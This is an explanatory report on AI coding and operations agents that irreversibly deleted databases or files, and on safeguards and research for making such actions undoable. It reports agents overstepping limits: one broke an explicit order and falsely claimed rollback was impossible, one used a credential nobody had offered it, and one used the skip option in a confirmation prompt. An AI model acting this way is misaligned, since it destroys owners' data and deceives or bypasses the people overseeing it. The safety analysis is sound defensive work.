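The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported in October 2026 that an AI agent had deleted a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its November 22 premiere. According to the newspaper's sources, the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mia Lindqvist, program director at the broadcaster, TV4, blamed the "human factor" and denied that an AI agent had acted independently. She added that most production companies use AI in their work,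 so her denial does not rule out that an employee was using an AI tool.

Both accounts agree that the edited season is gone and the backup did not work, but that the raw footage survives. Mastiff has to edit the season again from the start, and TV4 has moved the premiere to the following year. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to an irreversible loss, and the role of an AI agent is also least certain here.

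### How the cases compare

| Case | Did one call do the damage? | What had gone wrong before it? | Did backups survive? | What did the owner get back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Unclear, since SaaStr writes of "commands" | Test and live data shared one database | Yes, although the agent denied it | The data, through a rollback |
| PocketOS | Yes | A token with full access lay in an unrelated file | Railway's copies at another site did | All of it, by Sunday |
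| Claude Opus 5 and Prisma | Yes | The agent had direct access to the live database | Some did | Most of it, after rebuilding |
| Swedish television season | Unknown | The backup was not working | No | Only the raw footage |

In two of the four cases, a single call clearly did all the damage, but in both, something else had gone wrong first. PocketOS lost its database because the agent treated deletion as a repair, took a token nobody had offered it, and used it on a service that deleted disks immediately. If the token had covered only domain names, the same wrong guess would have produced an error message.

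The agents also went wrong in different ways. Replit's agent broke an explicit order. The PocketOS agent was overeager in taking the token and wrongly assumed that the volume held only test data. Claude Opus 5 had permission to repair the database, so its error looks like an honest mistake about which database it was using. None of these cases involved an attacker, and none of the accounts gives any sign that the agent had a long-term goal. In each case, the agent was trying to finish its current task.

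Other reports describe longer chains of errors. Madden mentions one in which a developer asked for a change to a single database field and lost 87 tables. The project's settings pointed to the production database. The tool blocked the destructive change pending confirmation, but its error message included the option to skip the check, and the agent used it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that, while trying to undo an earlier error, mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. In such cases the last call does the damage, but the agent would not have made it without the earlier mistake.

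PocketOS wasn't alone in keeping backups where the same action could destroy both them and the data. In March 2026 a developer lost a production database and its snapshots (saved copies of the whole disk), which held two and a half years of records, according to *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots* (NewMaxx, 2026). A Railway customer reported a similar loss on the company's support forum (johanstivenrengifo, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*). The customer had asked Railway's built-in agent to analyze a connection error. The agent set up a new database and deleted the old disk, which contained about 400 megabytes of backups. Abdelwahab wrote that this agent asks the user to review all destructive operations first, but the customer's post mentions no review.

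Most of these reports involve Claude, but the problem also occurs with other companies' models. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, described losing an entire database while trying to fix an administrator's access. The agent wrote afterwards that it had deleted all the tables while trying to reset a password. The user had to recover the information by hand.

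### What share of actions are irreversible?

The best evidence on frequency comes from a company studying the use of its own product. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which outside businesses build products on Claude. The calls date from late 2025 and early 2026. The study reports three main figures:

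- 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.
- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

The 0.8% share amounts to about 8,000 irreversible calls in this sample. If they were spread at random, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call, since $1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55$. But they must be concentrated in certain agents, because an agent that answers customers' emails makes many more of them than one that edits code on a laptop.

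Counting by calls also gives extra weight to long tasks. If an agent edits a file 50 times and then sends one email, only about 2% of its calls are irreversible, even though the task included an irreversible action. Nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, where agents make many small edits. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could therefore be much higher than 0.8%.

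Claude classified the calls. The researchers could not read the underlying conversations for privacy reasons, so they checked Claude's judgments against internal data where they could. Even a small error rate can greatly distort the measured frequency of a rare event. If only 0.2% of calls were irreversible, and Claude caught all of them but also mislabeled 0.6% of the others as irreversible, the measured share would still be about 0.8%.

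Claude can also mistake an irreversible action for a reversible one. In the July incident, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a disposable one. Another Claude model reading the same conversation might well make the same mistake and record the call as reversible. The 0.8% probably consists mostly of plainly irreversible actions, like the emails, and may leave out some of the accidents that matter most.

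For each call, Claude had the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. But Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into one session or see what a customer's software did with a call afterwards, so some of the actions may never have happened. For example, an email might have waited for an employee's approval, or a trade might have been part of a simulation. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest calls came from security tests.

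The figures on oversight are probably too high. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. A human can also be involved without being able to prevent harm. Lemkin, for example, was talking to Replit's agent throughout, which would presumably have counted as involvement.

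Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk, retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4, and deploying fixes to live web applications scored 3.6. Trading cryptocurrency scored 2.2 for risk but 7.7 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both scales. Anthropic advises using the scores only to compare actions with one another. The averages can also hide rare destructive actions, since a group of live deployments may contain thousands of harmless spelling corrections and one change that destroys a database.

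Most irreversible actions do no harm, because the user wanted them. Calculating a rate of harm from the 0.8% would require knowing how many of these actions were serious mistakes, which the study did not measure. As a hypothetical example, if one irreversible call in 10,000 were a serious mistake, there would be 0.8 serious mistakes per million tool calls, or about 800 a year for a provider that handled a billion calls a year. If only one irreversible call in a million were a serious mistake, the same provider would see about eight a year.

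### What news reports leave out

News reports can't fill this gap. They show that an event is possible and sometimes how it happened, but calculating a rate requires counting all such events and all the times an agent could have caused one.

The first count is incomplete. The Railway customer who lost the disk of backups got no replies on the forum and marked the case as solved. Other people may delete their posts or never write one, and a company that loses data has good reasons to keep quiet. Dramatic stories, however, attract attention. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Several reports can also describe the same event. The AI Incident Database lists three for the July case.

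Early reports also tend to overstate the loss, so counting permanent losses from them gives too high a number. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* reported that a rollback was not an option, and California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Lemkin could not roll back the changes. Both were repeating what the agent had told him. The PocketOS entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data.

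Larger tallies have the same weaknesses. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera sells a product for securing AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Its list is useful for finding original reports, which readers can check themselves. The total is not a rate, because the list doesn't include the number of agents that ran without trouble.

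A rising number of reports doesn't show that agents are becoming more dangerous. According to Anthropic, the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If reported accidents had doubled over the same weeks, the risk per user would have stayed the same. Experiments like *SNARE* don't show whether agents are becoming more dangerous either, since they measure overstepping rather than lasting damage.

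## Which actions can be undone, and how can systems be built to undo more of them?

Whether a mistaken deletion becomes a disaster depends largely on the operator's preparations. Lemkin and Crane both recovered their databases because the agents had not destroyed every copy. Operators can make many other kinds of action reversible too, mostly by changing the tools and services that an agent uses. Some actions can't be undone whatever the operator does, especially those that give information to other people.

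### How researchers grade actions

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. *Revisable by Design* uses four classes, and the last column of the table gives the nearest match.

| Class | When a call belongs to it | Suggested policy | Nearest class in *Revisable by Design* |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | It changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | Idempotent |
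| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Reversible |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Compensable |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | None |
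| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | Irreversible |

A class describes a call that works as requested, so it doesn't cover malfunctions. If a call has several effects, the least reversible one determines the class. The classifier assigns any tool it doesn't recognize to R4.

The same tool can fall into different classes depending on its arguments, the details an agent fills in when calling it. A file-editing tool with a preview option changes nothing when the option is on and rewrites the file when it is off. The browser tool `browser_find` looks harmless, and an AI model that helped with the ratings recommended R0 for it, but it can also save its output to a file. The classifier therefore starts from the class of the tool's broadest effect and lowers it only when the arguments match a narrowly defined safe form. Searching for dangerous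 words would not be enough, because a database query that begins with `SELECT` normally just reads data but can call a function that deletes rows.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on the software where it happens. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

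Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4. MCP lets a tool's maker attach hints, such as whether the tool only reads or might destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of those classes, about a quarter, conflicted with their own labels. Some conflict was inevitable because the hints cannot express compensation and so never produce an R2. More worrying, an operator relying on the hints would have let 20 tools run without asking, although their labels call for approval, and 14 of those tools were in R4.

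The labels are drafts written with AI assistance, so a conflict with one doesn't prove the hint is wrong. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI model's proposals in batches, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were higher.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of them with planted instructions. In 29 runs, the attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the responsible action. Once an agent has read any data, their rule puts every call that could send data out into R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. The rule would have paused all 29 actions for approval, against 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. The entire difference comes from treating web visits as possible leaks, since the address an agent requests can carry data out. When the researchers counted web visits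 as ordinary reads, their rule also caught 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the full rule required approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. The researchers didn't rerun the agents, so the replay doesn't show what the agents would have done after a refusal.

The two taxonomies disagree most clearly about sent messages. *Revisable by Design* treats an email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The difference comes from their purposes. *Revisable by Design* is about users who change their minds halfway through a task, and a correction may be all they need. Waghmare and Sufi want to know when an agent may act alone, and a correction helps little if the email contained a customer's medical history. Their choice is better for preventing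 harm, though it also puts harmless messages in R4, such as a lunch invitation to an outsider.

The word "idempotent" can also mislead, because *Revisable by Design* uses it only for actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file. In computing, it usually describes an operation that has no further effect when repeated, such as deleting a file.

*Revisable by Design* also defines a task's reversibility ratio, the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. If an agent has 20 tools and only one makes an irreversible change, the ratio is 0.95. The ratio is useful before the task starts, but it counts tools rather than calls, so it stays at 0.95 even if the agent makes most of its calls to the irreversible tool. *POLAR* instead gives each action a graded score based on how hard the action would be to reverse.

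*Revisable by Design* argues that a better model cannot make a call easier to undo once it has run. Only changes to the tools or workflow can, such as adding a cancel function, making changes reversible by default, or leaving irreversible steps until last. This follows almost directly from the paper's definitions, but it is the paper's most practical argument because it directs operators' attention to the design of their tools and workflows.

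### Limiting what one call can destroy

**Narrow and short-lived credentials.** A narrow credential limits how much damage an agent can do. Operators can use one only if the service offers it and explains what its credentials can do. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) quotes Crane as writing that PocketOS would never have stored its token if it had known that the token could delete volumes. Some credentials have no narrow version. According to Datta's *Railway's security incident* (2026), anyone with the connection string for a Prisma Postgres database can read and write all of it, because Prisma doesn't offer strings limited to certain tables or to reading. An operator could still restrict the agent by sending its queries through a small program that accepts only certain ones.

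If a credential is forgotten or stolen, it stays dangerous for less time when it expires quickly. The token in the PocketOS case was long-lived, as Abdelwahab wrote. A token that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens, according to daily.dev's summary of Abdelwahab's post. However, expiry doesn't stop an agent from making a mistake while its token is still valid.

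A **sandbox** is an enforced boundary on the files, networks and commands that an agent can reach. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) describes a typical product, a separate virtual computer where a coding agent can work and which the user destroys afterwards. A deletion inside it can destroy at most a disposable machine. But the user can also connect the sandbox to a private network so that the agent can work with existing databases, and the agent can then damage those databases. Someone also still has to decide which of the agent's results should leave the sandbox.

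A dry run reports what a command would do without running it. This doesn't reduce the damage the command could cause, but it lets someone see the effects in advance. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instructs its cloud-repair agent to use dry runs whenever it can, to catch errors. This works well for invalid commands. But a command to delete the wrong volume is valid, so its dry run would succeed, and would help only if a person or program compared the target with what the user wanted. The preview must also leave the system unchanged. The `prisma migrate diff` command sounded like a preview but emptied a live database.

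**Delaying a deletion** keeps it reversible for a while, though it affects just as much data. Railway, for example, holds deleted volumes for 48 hours. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps items for 30 days. Users can also empty the trash immediately, so an agent with that permission could still cause a permanent loss in two calls instead of one. Roboflow has permission controls for trashing and restoring items, and an operator would want to deny the agent permission to empty the trash.

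The delay has to be longer than it takes someone to notice the deletion. The PocketOS agent deleted the database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour hold would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed within minutes, but if the agent had deleted a rarely used archive, people might not have noticed before Monday.

A backup protects data from an agent's mistakes only if the agent's credentials can't delete the backup too. An operator can ensure this by storing copies in a separate account, under credentials that the agent never sees. Restoring a backup still loses any work done since it was made. With daily backups, a deletion at a random time loses 12 hours of work on average. Point-in-time recovery reduces this to minutes or less by also recording every change, so the owner can restore the database to just before the mistake. Railway began offering point-in-time recovery for MySQL databases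 in September 2026 as an early-access feature.

### Transactions and compensating actions

Databases have long had a stronger form of undo called a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. The database treats the changes as provisional until the program commits them, and discards them all if something fails first.

An agent's task rarely affects only one database. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives the example of a task that edits files, inserts database rows, updates a configuration and calls a web service. No single undo operation can reverse all four. The paper proposes giving each task an identifier and passing it to every system the task uses, so that the coordinating software could find all of the task's changes and reverse each one. It could restore a snapshot in systems that keep old versions and use a compensating action in those that don't.

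The usual method for chains of compensating actions is the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt it to language-model agents. They pair each step $T_i$ with a compensating action $C_i$. If step $T_j$ fails, the system runs

$$C_{j-1},\; C_{j-2},\; \dots,\; C_1$$

so it undoes the latest completed step first. In their example, agents book a trip in five steps: a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel turns out to be full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. The traveler ends up with no bookings but may still have to pay cancellation fees. The system also records which bookings depend on which, so that it can replan only the affected part of the trip.

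Chang and Geng tested the idea on four planning problems in March 2025, with Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 for comparison. In one problem, a traffic accident at 1:00 p.m. triples travel times to and from an airport while friends are on their way to a wedding. DeepSeek R1 sent the driver, Pat, to the airport at about 1:00, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40 in the original plan. SagaLLM avoids such errors by keeping a permanent log of completed actions outside the model. The example supports keeping such a log, but the evidence for compensation itself is thin. Chang and Geng describe individual schedules and give no success rates, and the problems involved rearranging plans, not canceling real bookings. They also write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, yet call o1's schedule feasible.

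A system can also postpone the steps that it can't undo. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has the agent make its local changes in a shadow copy of the files, and holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the task as a whole and either releases everything or discards it. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log, and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal on its own, but the message may reveal the key.

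Chen, Dong and colleagues ran 45 workflows that ended in a policy violation under ordinary execution. Cordon stopped all 45 before any outward action left the system, while versions of existing defenses stopped 14. The researchers built those versions themselves rather than testing the commercial products. Cordon also can't hold back an action when the agent needs its result to continue. For example, an agent that needs a confirmation number from an airline before it can book a hotel can't leave the flight booking in the outbox.

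### Rollback as a way to try again

STRATUS uses rollback to let agents repair live cloud services without making them worse. It scores the severity of a state $s$ as

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service guarantees, $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the $w$'s are positive weights. Before each repair attempt, the system records the current state. The agent then runs up to 20 commands. If severity is no higher than before, the system keeps the result, and otherwise an undo agent reverses the commands in order, starting with the last. For example, an upgrade that takes severity from 15 to 22 and then down to 11 stays in place, while one that goes from 15 to 24 to 30 ends with a return to 15.

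Severity after any attempt is therefore never higher than it was at the start, because each attempt either makes things no worse or is undone. The proof assumes that the undo is exact and that only one agent makes changes at a time. To meet the first condition, STRATUS blocks any command that has no undo or changes it into one that does. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen, Pan and colleagues concede that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, particularly when a change affects systems outside the cloud platform.

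The guarantee doesn't prevent harm while a bad upgrade is running, when customers still experience a severity of 30. The formula also has no term for lost data, so a repair that deleted a table nobody was using at the time could pass the test.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark. It solved 3 when it could retry without first undoing the failed attempt, and 2 when it could not retry at all. The difference is large, though the sample is small. STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems in a second benchmark, ITBench, but this result is less convincing. In eight of the ITBench problems, the simulated fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected part, which might not work in a real outage.

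*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of a coding agent's files and context (the text it is working from) each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint, writes itself a note about what went wrong, and continues from there.

In one test of AgentRewind, an agent had to repair an astronomy library and catalog a set of image files without changing six files that were broken on purpose for testing. It ran the cataloging program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent without rewind tried to recreate the broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost its repairs to the library. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the cataloging, kept its repairs and used the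 right setting.

Across 82 engineering tasks with the GPT-5.4 model, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. The researchers then removed one part of it at a time:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files restored, but not the context | 65.9% |
| Both restored, but no note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Context restored, but not the files | 43.9% |
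| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |

Restoring only the context was worse than never rewinding, presumably because the agent no longer knew about changes that were still in its files. An operator who lets users rewind a conversation should therefore restore the files too. The tasks also made recovery easier because the benchmark showed the agent which requirement it had failed after each submission, whereas an agent at work may get no sign that it has destroyed something.

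A system that can undo actions must also choose how far back to go. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) have a model look for the latest checkpoint without the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible. Their method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives they tested. *Revisable by Design* uses a similar rule when a user changes the request, returning to the point just before the earliest action that conflicts with the change. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this matched the quality of starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

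Such systems are still unusual in research. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 of them, about 6%, provide any rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 restore only the agent's own memory, and Ding and colleagues conclude that undoing effects on the outside world is rarer still. They counted published work, so the share of commercial products with an undo function could be quite different.

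### One deleted volume, with different safeguards

Suppose a company takes 20 bookings an hour, day and night, and stores them on one volume. At 4 p.m., an agent that is supposed to delete a test disk sends a request to delete this volume instead. The table shows each safeguard on its own.

| Safeguard | What happens | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| None, with backups on the same volume | The data and the backups both disappear | Every booking |
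| A token that covers only web domains | The server returns an error | Nothing |
| A sandbox with a copy of the data and no route to the original | The agent deletes the copy | The time needed to make another copy |
| A dry run, and a program that checks the target against a list of live volumes | The program stops the request | Nothing, if the list is complete |
| A 48-hour delay | The volume goes offline but the data survives | Bookings missed until someone restores it |
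| A 2 a.m. backup in a separate account | The volume disappears | 14 hours of bookings (280), plus those missed during the repair |
| Point-in-time recovery from a separate account | The volume disappears | Perhaps a few minutes of bookings, plus those missed during the repair |

This agent can't use the narrow token because its job is to delete disks. The operator could limit the agent's token to the test environment if the hosting company offers that option. Otherwise the operator has to rely mainly on the delay and the separate backup. The delay preserves even the newest bookings if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours, and the backup remains available after that.

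AgentRewind could not reverse the deletion, because it restores only the agent's working directory and the volume is at the hosting company. STRATUS would block the deletion or replace it with something recoverable if its rules classified the command as destructive. Cordon would hold the request until the end of the task, when its check might or might not detect that the volume was the wrong one. A compensating action would be useless, because creating a new volume would only produce an empty disk.

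### Where undoing fails

A disclosed secret can't be made secret again, so its owner can only make it worthless before someone uses it. In an October 2026 attack on Railway, which did not involve an agent's mistake, engineers noticed the intruder six and a half hours after the first break-in, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). The intruder obtained and decrypted stored customer settings, which can include passwords and keys, from up to 1.85% of workspaces. The thieves then ran up a bill of about $740,000 for AI services on other people's accounts, according to a November 2026 TechRadar report.

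Even canceling a stolen password can go wrong. Datta warns Prisma's customers that creating a new connection string leaves the old one working, so an owner who stops there hasn't shut out the thief. Many other secrets, such as a patient's medical history, can't be replaced the way a key can.

Sent messages pose a milder version of the same problem. Holding outgoing messages for a few minutes helps an operator more than sending corrections afterwards, because a message still in the outbox can be withdrawn as easily as a delayed deletion can be cancelled.

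Payments are also easiest to stop before they settle. After that, a refund is a new payment, and the recipient may refuse to make it or may have already spent the money.

None of the software rollbacks described here can undo physical damage. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to physical objects in R3, because recovery usually takes a person or an outside process. If a laboratory agent overheats a sample, someone can prepare another, provided the laboratory has more of the material. A spare sample in a different freezer serves the same purpose as a separate backup, but an operator has to set it aside before the agent starts.

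The least obvious failure is an undo that works but destroys something else. In the booking example, suppose the company starts an empty database on Friday evening to keep taking bookings, and the hosting company recovers the old volume on Sunday. Replacing the new database with the old one would erase the weekend's bookings. Someone has to merge the two, and may find that the same car was promised to two customers.

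Waghmare and Sufi produced this kind of loss in controlled tests. They let an agent edit a text file, had someone else change a different paragraph, and then undid the agent's edit in several ways. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the other person's change every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge made no change and left the conflict unresolved. In a database test, the agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Dropping the table to undo the agent's action also deleted that row. A check that only compared the database with its earlier state would still have reported success, because the two matched exactly.

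*DART* (2026) concludes that checkpoints are not enough when people or programs have already built on the state that a rollback would remove. A system also needs a rule for deciding which rollbacks are safe. STRATUS avoids the problem by allowing only one agent to make changes at a time, which is practical for a short repair but would not be for a team sharing a code repository all day. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a colleague saved new work on top of an agent's commit (a saved set of changes). Git's usual command for undoing the latest commit then removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The researchers prevented this by first checking whether the latest commit was still the agent's.

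## Can a learning agent avoid fatal mistakes it has never seen?

An agent that learns only by trial and error cannot reliably avoid a fatal mistake it has never seen, because it finds out that an action is fatal by taking it, and by then the harm cannot be undone. It needs knowledge from another source, such as a map, a record of earlier accidents, a written rule or a person to ask. Research on safe exploration (learning by trial while avoiding unrecoverable errors) is largely about how to supply that knowledge.

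### Two worlds with the same history

Suppose an agent has a familiar action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and an action it has never tried. In one possible world, the new action gives a reward of 1 per step forever, while in the other, trying it once means the agent never receives any reward again. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a puzzle of this kind "Heaven or Hell".

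Until the agent tries the new action, it receives the same observations and rewards in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it is certain to avoid the trap in Hell, it is also certain to miss the reward in Heaven.

The cost is easy to work out. Suppose the agent has $T$ steps and first tries the new action at step $t$. In Heaven, it loses 0.5 on each of the $t-1$ steps it waited. In Hell, it loses 0.5 on every step from the trial onward. The two losses add up to

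$$0.5(t-1) + 0.5(T-t+1) = 0.5\,T$$

An agent that never tries the action loses $0.5T$ in Heaven and nothing in Hell, which gives the same total. Since the total is the same for every $t$, the agent can't reduce it by waiting or by choosing at random. Every agent therefore loses at least $0.25T$ in one of the two worlds. That is 250 over 1,000 steps and 250,000 over a million, so running for longer doesn't help.

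A prior belief can settle the choice. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to Hell, trying the action has an expected reward of $1-p$ per step, so it should try only if $p$ is below 0.5. But that belief is itself the outside knowledge, and the agent can't safely check it.

The agent can escape the dilemma if it can tell the worlds apart by some harmless observation. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database guessed that the disk belonged to the test environment when it could have tried to check. A language model also starts with a lot of knowledge from its training text, so it doesn't need to delete a database to learn what deletion does. But it often lacks local knowledge, such as which of two disks holds the live data.

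Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents that are asymptotically optimal in every world a computer could simulate. Such an agent's expected reward eventually approaches the best it could get from wherever it then is. This standard is lenient, because an agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet it by making the best of its situation. Even so, they show that such an agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any way to destroy itself.

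The proof extends the argument about two worlds. Suppose the agent gives up on some course of action after $n$ attempts. One of the worlds in which it must do well matches the real one so far, but gives the maximum reward forever after attempt $n+1$. The agent can't rule this world out, so it has to try again, and the same reasoning applies after every further attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 of them is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. The proof assumes that the real world doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found such a reward could stop looking.

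A sensible agent has to leave some questions unanswered. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly, but he never tested it. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian agent, which weighs possible worlds by their probability. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown date, and may never give a reward. At the start, trying the second action is worth 0.59. After a failed trial at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another trial is now worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying and may permanently miss a higher reward.

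### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel proposed in 2012 that a learner should explore only where it can probably return. They choose a home state $s_0$ and a safety level $\delta$, and call an exploration policy $\pi_o$ safe if some return policy $\pi_r$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\!\left[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\right] \ge \delta$$

Here $\beta$ is the agent's belief about the world's transition probabilities $P$, and $S_T$ is the agent's state at the random time $T$ when someone recalls it. $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it doesn't. With $\delta = 0.98$, the agent must have at least a 98% chance, by its own beliefs, of getting home when someone recalls it without warning.

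The agent must use the same return policy in every world it considers possible. Suppose the way home is to the left in half of these worlds and straight ahead in the other half, and a wrong turn is fatal. A way home exists in every world, but the agent has only a 50% chance of taking it. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that actions can't be sorted into safe and unsafe ones, because an action that is acceptable once may be too risky for an agent that plans to repeat it.

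Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. It subtracts a penalty for every uncertain move, so it may reject a safe policy, but it never accepts one whose probability of being safe is below $\delta$ under the agent's beliefs.

The test used a simulated rover exploring a real stretch of Martian terrain, 2 km by 1 km, for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter a crater and never get out. Its score was how much it reduced the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of its height map.

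| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. But relaxing the requirement from 98% to 70% let the rover learn almost five times as much, though it also allowed up to a 30% chance of stranding it. With a requirement of 100%, the rover could not explore at all.

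The rover could avoid craters it had never entered because it had a height map measured from orbit and could gauge slopes from a distance. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) used a statistical model to predict unseen terrain from nearby measurements. On a smaller area of Mars, its rover explored over 80% of the ground it could safely reach. A version that avoided dangerous slopes but didn't check whether it could get back soon got stuck. The paper concludes that a rover must check both the slopes and the way back, since a place it can return from may still be dangerous to visit.

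STRATUS, the cloud-repair system, applies a similar restriction to a language-model agent by blocking or rewriting commands that can't be undone. Its outside knowledge is a set of rules that identify those commands, so it doesn't have to learn which they are by running them.

### Learning to reset the world

If nobody can tell an agent in advance which situations are dangerous, it can practice returning to where it started. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy restores the starting position so a person doesn't have to do it between attempts.

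The system also uses the reset policy to block actions. Before each action, it estimates $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, the reset policy's expected reward if the action goes ahead. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 for a failed one, this is the chance that the reset will succeed. When the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, the system cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy.

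Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method in simulation, counting the "hard resets" for which a real robot would need a person:

- In a small grid world, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78%, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task.
- A robot arm that could push a puck out of its own reach learned to earn the same reward with half as many hard resets as under ordinary training.
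- A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and earned more, probably because it spent less time stuck after falling.

A newly trained estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar places, so the system normally used 20 neural networks and canceled the action if any of them gave a low value. With only one network, the robot arm failed to learn the task.

The method does not prevent the first accident. Eysenbach and colleagues write that an agent can't learn to avoid a danger "until we have visited that state (or a similar state)". The runner has to fall off the cliff a few times, which does no harm in a simulator. A company with one production database can't let an agent destroy it even once, but it could let the agent practice on a copy. The practice would help only if the agent recognized the real database as similar to the copy.

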